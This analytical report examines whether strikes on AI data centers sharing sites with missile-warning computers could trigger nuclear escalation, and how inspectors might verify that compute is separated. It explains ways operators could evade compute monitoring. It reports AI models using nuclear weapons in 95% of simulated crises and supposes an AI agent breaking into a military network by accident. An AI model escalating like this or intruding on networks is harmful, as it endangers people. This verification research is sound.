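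A software partition lets military and commercial work run on the same chips. Many modern processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a trusted execution environment, which hides a customer's code and data even from the cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that customers could also use it to prove selected facts about their work without revealing the rest. An outsider's only evidence would be a cryptographic certificate. A Chinese inspector would have to trust a chip designed by an American company, and the operator could change the partition in minutes.

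The separation that best protects warning computers from a missile is therefore also the easiest to check, though probably the most expensive.

### Chip records, inspections and network monitoring

Research on checking such claims grew out of a separate worry that someone might secretly train a dangerous model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that software built into AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep enough records to show an inspector how training had produced those weights. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so nobody could quietly build up a large stockpile.

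*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed twelve methods, including inspections of data centers and chip factories. Another was to compare a site's electricity use with what its owner had reported. If a company said half its chips were idle but the site was drawing full power, that would be reason to question the company's claim.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data moving between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They thought any one of these could eventually be enough to verify an agreement, but that operators could probably evade the technical ones until much more research was done. Interviews and whistleblower programs need little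 new technology, but they depend on people being willing to talk, and an employee who revealed a secret military data hall would risk prison in either country.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly found that the methods best suited to a treaty mostly still need research, while those that governments could use now would do little to verify one.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a monitoring device on the connections into and out of a data center. For all traffic, the device would record the time and a hash, which is a short code that changes if the data changes at all. Inspectors couldn't read the traffic from the hashes, but they could later ask the operator to show that its declared work had produced them.

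This may be the most promising technical method for finding a hidden warning hall, because such a hall needs a constant stream of data from satellites and radars, which the operator would have to explain. But the device is only a schematic design so far, and inspectors who overlooked one cable or antenna would miss the stream.

### Recognizing training without reading its content

In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then draw less power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. They also update the model's weights, which chips doing inference never do. Three studies in 2026 used these differences to recognize training without seeing the model or its data.

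*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and power. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor clamped around the power cables of a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data center and tracked the rhythm of the power draw with a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy.

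| Study | Main result | When the operator disguises training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work | 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest cases | An operator who controls the machines could falsify the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% caught for three disguises; 48% to 88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip tested; inspectors need access to the machine |
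| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training runs detected in five minutes | 87% of the best-hidden runs caught within a day | Simulated power data |

False alarms matter too, since an inspector who wrongly accuses a nuclear power of cheating could cause the crisis that the inspections were meant to prevent. The whole-site meter has a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute reading. At 288 readings a day, inspectors who relied on single readings would wrongly flag an innocent site about three times daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the readings, which cuts the false-alarm rate to about one in a thousand per day.

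The meter detects a regular rhythm in power use, which some large batches of inference also produce. Batteries can smooth the rhythm away, and a company might install them simply to protect the electric grid. Inspectors would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips. A company could also disguise training by changing the computation itself, but in a small test, the most successful disguise needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

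These results are useful for a treaty that limits training, but much less so for entanglement. The studies look for training at a site declared for other uses, whereas a government worried about missile warning needs to find a little military computing at a site declared for training. A hall with 50 AI servers would draw about half a megawatt, or 0.05% of the power for computing hardware at New Carlisle. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that computing on such a small scale could fall within a power sensor's margin of error. Some warning software may not use AI at all.

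Even a perfect detector would show only that a chip was running inference, because summarizing intercepted messages takes much the same arithmetic as summarizing school essays. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considered adding a secure processor to each AI chip that would lock the chip if it detected military use. They thought the chip would have difficulty detecting whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

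Scher and Thiergart suggest a filter that checks every request and answer but reports to the foreign government only whether the content is permitted. They expect a ban on a whole subject to be easier to enforce than a ban on using it for attacks, so a filter might recognize missile tracks quite well but enforce a general rule against military use poorly. The operator would also have to send all requests and answers through the filter, and someone would have to examine the blocked material without leaking it.

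Their more practical proposal for proving that a site does not train frontier models is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In their example, which uses Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights, a group of 128 chips has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second during ordinary training to stay synchronized with the other groups. During inference, the group needs only about 85 kilobytes a second because it exchanges text instead of corrections to every weight.

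Limiting the connection to 125 kilobytes a second would still allow inference but would make training roughly 100 times slower, even if the developer used known methods to exchange much less data. Loading the model over that connection would take about 75 days, so the operator would occasionally need to use a faster link while inspectors watched.

The owner of a military data hall could use this to show that the hall took no part in frontier training, without revealing what it was used for. A rival worried only about superintelligence would then have less reason to attack it.

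### Inspecting a campus declared free of military work

Suppose a government declares that a one-gigawatt campus does no military work and lets inspectors in. The inspectors count the chips, install meters and find that 95% of the computing power goes to a single training run.

The remaining 5% is 50 megawatts, about a hundred times what the 50-server warning hall would need. If 50 of the roughly 100,000 servers handled warning data and the inspectors examined a random 1% of all the servers, they would have about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the 50. They would still have to recognize the work. Looking for locked rooms and unexplained cables would be more effective.

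Power readings also don't show who will use the model. When training ends, an officer can carry a copy of the weights to a classified network without changing those readings. Such a transfer matters to a rival that fears the model itself, but it doesn't make the campus part of the warning system.

The same chips could be answering military requests the day after a training run ends. Permanent meters would show that the training pattern had stopped, but not who was now using the chips. In a crisis, the government might also expel the inspectors, perhaps because its military suddenly wanted the chips, and the rival would probably assume the worst.

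The inspection reveals nothing about undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart think governments should track AI chips rather than hope to find secret data centers. Tracking could help expose a hidden frontier cluster, which needs thousands of advanced chips, but it would be much less useful for finding a warning center that could run on a few racks of older ones.

The inspection would still have some value. If the rival later bombed the campus, it could say that it had chosen a site where its own inspectors had found no military work. The victim's leaders would have more reason to believe this than if the attacker had known nothing about the site.

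### What an inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the monitored state. A Belfer Center seminar summary, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, notes that monitoring could reveal other military capabilities or targets.

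Disclosing what an AI campus is used for creates two risks. To show that a training run isn't military, a company may have to reveal information about its methods, data or customers that would be valuable to rival AI developers. A government could mark the buildings that support nuclear command so that attackers can avoid them, but an enemy planning a nuclear first strike could use the markings to choose targets.

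Inspecting only the sites that do no warning work doesn't fully solve this. If a government opened 24 of its 25 largest campuses, foreign planners would suspect that the other one did warning work. A promise to keep warning work out of every frontier training campus would reveal less, because the warning computers could be in any of thousands of other buildings. Inspectors would still need access to all 25 campuses to verify that promise.

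Civilian uses make an agreement even harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states may want to limit competition over a military technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. A government could scrap a missile without affecting its banks, but it could hardly close its cloud data centers to reassure a rival.

### How inspectors told bombers and missiles apart

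Bombers posed a similar problem because the same type can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Under the SALT II agreement of 1979, the United States added curved fairings to the wings of B-52G bombers that carried nuclear cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. It later made its B-1B bombers conventional-only, partly by blocking the fittings for external cruise missiles, and let Russian inspectors examine them. Even so, Russia complained that it could not confirm that some B-52H bombers had been converted.

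*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it did not. The missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that experts have no comparable measurement for an AI system.

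A server's work is also much easier to change than a bomber's. An operator can turn a chatbot server into a radar-processing server by loading different software, whereas mechanics need time and tools to undo a conversion on a bomber, and an inspector may notice. The closest equivalent to a blocked fitting is probably the lack of a link to military sensors. A campus without one would need new cables or antennas before it could process live warnings, and inspectors could look for those.

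The diplomatic foundation is weak too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and China was never a party to it.

### The incentive to mix workloads

A government that expects sabotage may not want to prove that its campuses are purely commercial. Suppose a rival would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war to delay a model by six months, but not a one-in-fifty chance. The government might then deter an attack on a campus of 100,000 servers by moving fifty servers from its warning system onto the site.

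The openness about data centers that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends would take this protection away from a purely commercial campus.

However, mixing deters a rival only if the rival knows or suspects that the warning computers are there. Announcing them would tell an enemy where to find part of the warning system, while hiding them completely would create the danger without deterring the rival. A government might therefore prefer to refuse inspections and say nothing, which would leave the rival guessing even if the campus were entirely commercial. Outsiders could not distinguish this from ordinary military secrecy.

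There are other reasons to keep military work separate from frontier training. Officers who run a warning system would presumably object to using it to shield a company's chips, commercial customters might leave, and the law of armed conflict requires separation where feasible. Governments seem more likely to mix workloads to save money and time than to shield chips, much as the Soviet Union based nuclear and conventional forces together for convenience. That would be just as dangerous, and the rival might still suspect a deliberate plan to protect the chips.

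### The US-China incident channel

When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up a dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American version uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

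The direct alert channel between the U.S. and China was still under development on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). It would cover serious incidents involving each country's models, and the governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing the models. Neither government's announcement mentioned military computing, inspections or attacks on data centers.

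The channel could still prevent one kind of mistake. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network by accident, Chinese officers might think the United States was attacking their command system. A quick message could explain what had happened and help them shut the agent out. They would be more likely to believe it if the two sides had already handled smaller incidents together. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two sides need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

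After a missile strike, the attacker could use the channel to say that it had aimed only at AI, but the victim would have no quick way to check. The victim might be able to send a more useful message if the campus had held warning computers. Its leaders could tell the attacker that it had hit part of their nuclear warning system and must stop. This would reveal a secret they had kept throughout peacetime, but the strike would already have damaged the computers.

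## December 2026: does the escalation argument apply to AI infrastructure?

Acton's three escalation mechanisms concern radars, satellites and transmitters that nuclear forces are known to rely on. There is no public evidence that any nuclear-armed state relies on a commercial AI campus in that way. A strike on a campus could still set off one of the mechanisms, but only under conditions that are hard to meet and differ for each mechanism.

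### Crisis instability

A strike on an AI site would create pressure for early nuclear use only if the victim's leaders feared losing their nuclear weapons or their ability to command them. They might fear this because the strike damaged the command system, or because they took it as a sign that attacks on their missiles would follow.

Losing a site that only trains models would not damage the command system. When Yandex lost its supercomputers to strikes in October, Russia's leaders treated the strikes as attacks on the economy.

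China is a more worrying case. Acton and colleagues reported in 2018 that China and Russia doubted they could deter even a non-nuclear American first strike, partly because American missile defenses might intercept any weapons that survived it. Golden Dome gives both countries more reason for that doubt. China also has a fairly small arsenal and is preparing to launch on warning, so losing the computers that process its warnings would matter more now than it would have in 2018.

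The available evidence suggests that the PLA runs commercial models on its own isolated networks, and none of it concerns missile warning. An American strike on a Chinese AI data center would cause crisis instability only if that evidence is badly incomplete or Chinese leaders expected the United States to go on to attack other targets. They could easily expect that if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

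American leaders have had little reason to fear that China or Russia could disarm them. Acton and colleagues thought this could change if the communications that reach American nuclear forces became vulnerable. The Pentagon plans to connect those communications more closely with the rest of its command networks. Fujimoto and Benz point out that integrating nuclear command, control and communications is one of the five lines of effort in its 2022 strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all the services. The strategy relies on AI to sort the incoming data. But it doesn't show what the Pentagon has installed, and the nuclear systems may exchange very little data with the others.

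### Misinterpreted warning

The victim would mistake a strike on an AI site for preparation for nuclear war only if it thought that the attacker might want a nuclear war, that destroying the site would help the attacker fight one, and that the attacker knew this. A hall that processes missile warnings would be worth destroying before a nuclear attack, but a hall full of chips training a chatbot would not.

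If Golden Dome's command software ran in a commercial cloud, that cloud could become the dangerous kind of site. A Chinese attack on it to help conventional missiles reach American bases would closely resemble Acton's original example.

The argument therefore fits computers that run finished software much better than the training clusters that worry supporters of MAIM. The two kinds of computer may not stay separate, however, because the PLA would probably want to use a system capable enough to frighten Washington.

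### The damage-limitation window

This mechanism applies mainly to the United States, because it plans to limit damage in a nuclear war. An attack on an AI site would matter if the site helped to find mobile launchers or guide interceptors, if nothing could quickly replace it, and if the president thought the war might turn nuclear.

This mechanism is the closest of the three to what AI already does, because analysts use AI to search satellite images. If China destroyed the computers that did this work, American officers would find launchers more slowly, and the president might feel that the United States was losing its chance to limit damage.

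However, the software can run in more than one place, and it is useless without the satellites and aircraft that supply the images, so China could do more harm to these plans by attacking those sensors. Losing a training site would matter even less. If a better launcher-finding model arrives six months late, the United States is no worse off than it was the day before the strike, so its leaders would not have the fear of losing an existing capability that makes leaders feel they must act before it is too late.

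### What each government knows

The victim usually knows what its own site does, although its leaders may not know in the first few minutes after an attack. The attacker may not know that the site has a warning hall.

The attacker can therefore underestimate how alarming the strike will be. The victim can also overestimate how much the attacker knew, because officers who have worked in a warning center for years may find it hard to believe that a foreign intelligence service overlooked it.

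The attacker also has little published policy to go on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring attacks on AI systems and infrastructure a significant gap. It recommends committing to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, and keeping the detailed policy mostly classified while publishing a shorter, vaguer version. A rival could learn from the public version that the United States would respond, but probably not which data centers it considered part of its nuclear forces.

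Meanwhile, the victim has to guess what will come next. The choice of target is one of the few clues available at once.

### A worked example

Suppose leaders hear that missiles have hit their territory but do not yet know the target. They consider only two explanations: the rival wants only to slow their AI, or it is starting an attack on their nuclear forces and command system. For illustration, suppose they give the second explanation a probability of 2% in calm times and 20% in a crisis.

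They then learn that the missiles hit a particular AI site. A rival that wanted only to slow AI would have chosen this site with probability 0.5, since it might have preferred another campus or a chip factory. A rival starting the wider attack would have chosen it with probability 0.05 if the site only trained models, but 0.4 if it also processed missile warnings.

Bayes' rule combines the leaders' earlier belief with how well each explanation predicts the choice of target. For a shared site in a crisis, the probability that a nuclear-related attack is starting is:

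(0.20 × 0.4) ÷ (0.20 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.08 ÷ 0.48, or about 17%.

| What leaders know | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles have hit something | 2% | 20% |
| The target only trained models | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| The target also processed missile warnings | 1.6% | 17% |
| The same, and the attacker knew about the warning work | 7.5% | 50% |

In a crisis, leaders are much reassured if they learn that the target was a training-only site, because their estimate falls from 20% to 2.4%. If the site was shared, the estimate falls only to 17%, so sharing removes most of that reassurance.

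The bottom row changes one assumption, the chance that a rival wanting only to slow AI would choose this campus. It falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because a rival that knew about the warning hall would presumably look for another campus. The strike is then much harder to explain as an attempt only to slow AI, and the estimate in a crisis rises to 50%. If leaders were instead certain that the attacker had never heard of the hall, they would have no more reason for alarm than after a strike on a training-only site, and the estimate would return to 2.4%.

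The victim's guess about what the attacker knew therefore matters as much as what the site was doing. This is another argument against advertising a warning hall to protect the chips beside it. The announcement might prevent some attacks, but if one happened anyway, the victim's leaders would find it much harder to believe the motive was innocent.

Waiting also helps leaders judge whether a wider attack has begun. Suppose the other radars and satellites are still working an hour later. Assume this was certain to happen if the rival wanted only to slow AI, but had a one-in-five chance if the rival had begun a wider attack. The estimated probability of a wider attack then falls from 17% to about 4%. Leaders can risk waiting that hour only if they trust their remaining sensors to detect any incoming missiles.

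Very few presidents would launch nuclear weapons because of a 17% chance that an attack was starting. Many would put bombers and missiles on alert, and the attacker would then have to judge what the alert meant.

### Objections and replies

Important parts of nuclear command, such as the alternate command centers, are hardened against attack. Commercial data centers aren't, so the officers responsible for missile warning have good reason not to depend on them. From what is public, this separation appears to hold today, but it may not last. Acton blames cost-cutting since the Cold War for the loss of redundancy in the American system, and shared computing could look like another sensible way to save money.

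Backups help more against crisis instability than against misinterpreted warning. Leaders who can still command their forces have less reason to use them early. But even if the backup center works perfectly, they may still wonder whether the rival attacked the main one as a first step toward blinding them.

The layout of the network matters as well. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that a network with a few large hubs and limited routes between them is efficient but can fail badly after a single attack, while one with many small nodes and several routes is much more resilient. The article combines this with the question of whether nuclear and conventional systems share the network:

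| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

A frontier AI campus is about as large a hub as anyone has built, so moving missile warning onto one would put it in the top left corner. Separation has a drawback too, because an attacker can be more certain of what it is hitting. These are hypotheses, not findings, and they concern hacking rather than missile strikes. The article also reviews statistical studies, war games and surveys in which cyber operations did not lead to more violent crises. Those results are reassuring about covert sabotage of an ordinary training site, but less so about an intrusion into a warning system, which would be much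 rarer.

For sites that only train AI models, the slow effect of losing a training run seems close to a decisive objection to the escalation argument. A government that has lost six months of AI progress has plenty of time to decide how to respond, but much less if the same campus was also running software that its forces needed that day.

Another objection is that Acton's argument assumes a conventional war in which each side is already attacking the other's sensors. After a peacetime strike on one campus, the victim's satellites would still work and its diplomats could still call the attacker. The worked example would then start at 2% instead of 20%.

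But governments might not choose a calm moment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

The strike could also start the conventional war. If the United States bombed a Chinese training site that had no military use, and China retaliated against American bases, the two countries might within days be attacking each other's satellites and radars for ordinary military reasons. Acton's original argument would then apply in full, even though the AI site had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. This may well be the most likely route from an attack on AI to a nuclear crisis, and keeping warning computers off AI campuses would not block it.

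Acton and colleagues add that leaders who think inadvertent escalation is unlikely make it more probable, because they take fewer precautions in peacetime and are more inclined during a war to assume that an ambiguous attack was deliberate.

### Escalation without a misreading

A country might also escalate because it understood the strike correctly. If its leaders believed that advanced AI would decide which country dominated the next century, they could regard the destruction of their best AI project as a catastrophe in itself. The escalation could still be inadvertent on the attacker's side, since the attacker might not have expected this response.

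An assurance that the missiles were aimed only at AI would calm leaders who feared a nuclear attack, but it would confirm the fears of leaders who saw AI as the key to their country's survival.

In the Los Alamos paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) suggest that a lead of several months in AI could bring a massive strategic advantage and tempt a rival to strike AI infrastructure. They expect countries' red lines to depend on how integral AI is to their military capabilities. An army that ran its logistics and targeting on one AI system would have an obvious reason to fight to protect it.

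Whether the escalation argument applies also depends on what governments believe AI will do later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that one country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every field indefinitely. They doubt that AI would make this possible, because the leading country would still have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. But a country that believed a rival could gain such an advantage might risk nuclear war to prevent it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

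Experts disagree widely about how likely a government is to attack a rival's AI project. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of the range and Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* at the low end. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

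China may not see American AI in these terms. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, but observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they stay sceptical, China has less reason to attack an American campus and perhaps less reason to fight over a Chinese one.

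Advanced AI could also threaten nuclear forces directly. Rendall and colleagues describe concerns that it might locate submarines and mobile missiles, or create an impenetrable missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods. A government that believed the concerns would fear losing its deterrent within a few years, and might bomb its rival's data centers first. The pressure to act early would then fall on the attacker.

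Separate buildings, inspections for hidden warning halls and a crisis hotline would do little about this. Patell and Guest propose that the United States try to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They suggest, for example, making public commitments or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models follow.

Patell and Guest see two difficulties with such a promise. A country that would suffer for breaking it today might suffer very little once it had overwhelming power, and the officials who made the promise might change their minds or lose office. Patell and Guest think the promise could still help if rivals are unsure what AI can do and what Washington wants. Such rivals might need only enough reassurance to keep them from choosing war.

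### War games and models

Researchers rely on war games here because, as War on the Rocks notes, there are no nuclear wars between states to observe. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the most relevant game, which took place in early 2023. CSIS recruited 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, to play Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a fictional rival that also had nuclear weapons. The organizers scripted Purple to escalate in every round. They randomly assigned the players to two groups and told only one group how advanced Purple's military AI was.

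In the final round, Purple attacked Green's intelligence satellites, major early-warning radars, bomber bases and submarine ports with conventional weapons. It also threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back. This attack was far more serious than the loss of one data center, yet both groups' responses stayed below the nuclear threshold. The players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while the others chose stronger conventional ones. The difference was statistically significant.

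That result counts against the idea that damage to a warning system leads quickly to nuclear use. It also suggests that officials respond more forcefully when they don't know what a rival's AI can do. But the game stopped after three rounds, so the players never faced Purple's reply, and they chose from a fixed list of responses. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and more players from outside the United States.

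The players also discussed whether to attack large data hubs. Those who knew about Purple's AI wanted to limit such attacks because the hubs often share sites with energy and telecommunications equipment, and civilian deaths could draw Purple into further escalation. They were worried about civilians and the economy rather than nuclear command. CSIS's account is not entirely consistent, since it also lists data processing among that group's preferred targets.

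Two studies published in 2026 replaced the human players with AI models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. When a model used nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down in only 4 of 28 cases. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and concluded that the cause of such escalation is still unknown.

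These results are weak evidence of how a president would react to a strike on a data center. CSIS's experienced human players were far more cautious than the models, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. The models' behavior would matter more if leaders asked a model how to interpret a strike.

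RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding AI-designed "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable. These results depend on the payoffs in the model, and real governments may value AI quite differently.

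In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) map how rivals might try to cut off one another's chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. They think it is plausible that data centers serving armed forces will join airfields and missile silos on target lists. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a strike is or what would follow.

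No published game seems to compare a strike on a training-only site with one on a site that also handles missile warnings. CSIS's design could make this comparison with a few changes. Every group of players would receive the same report of missiles hitting an AI campus. Some groups would also learn that the campus processed missile warnings, and some of those would learn that the attacker had known this. The organizers could then count how many players in each group put their nuclear forces on alert.
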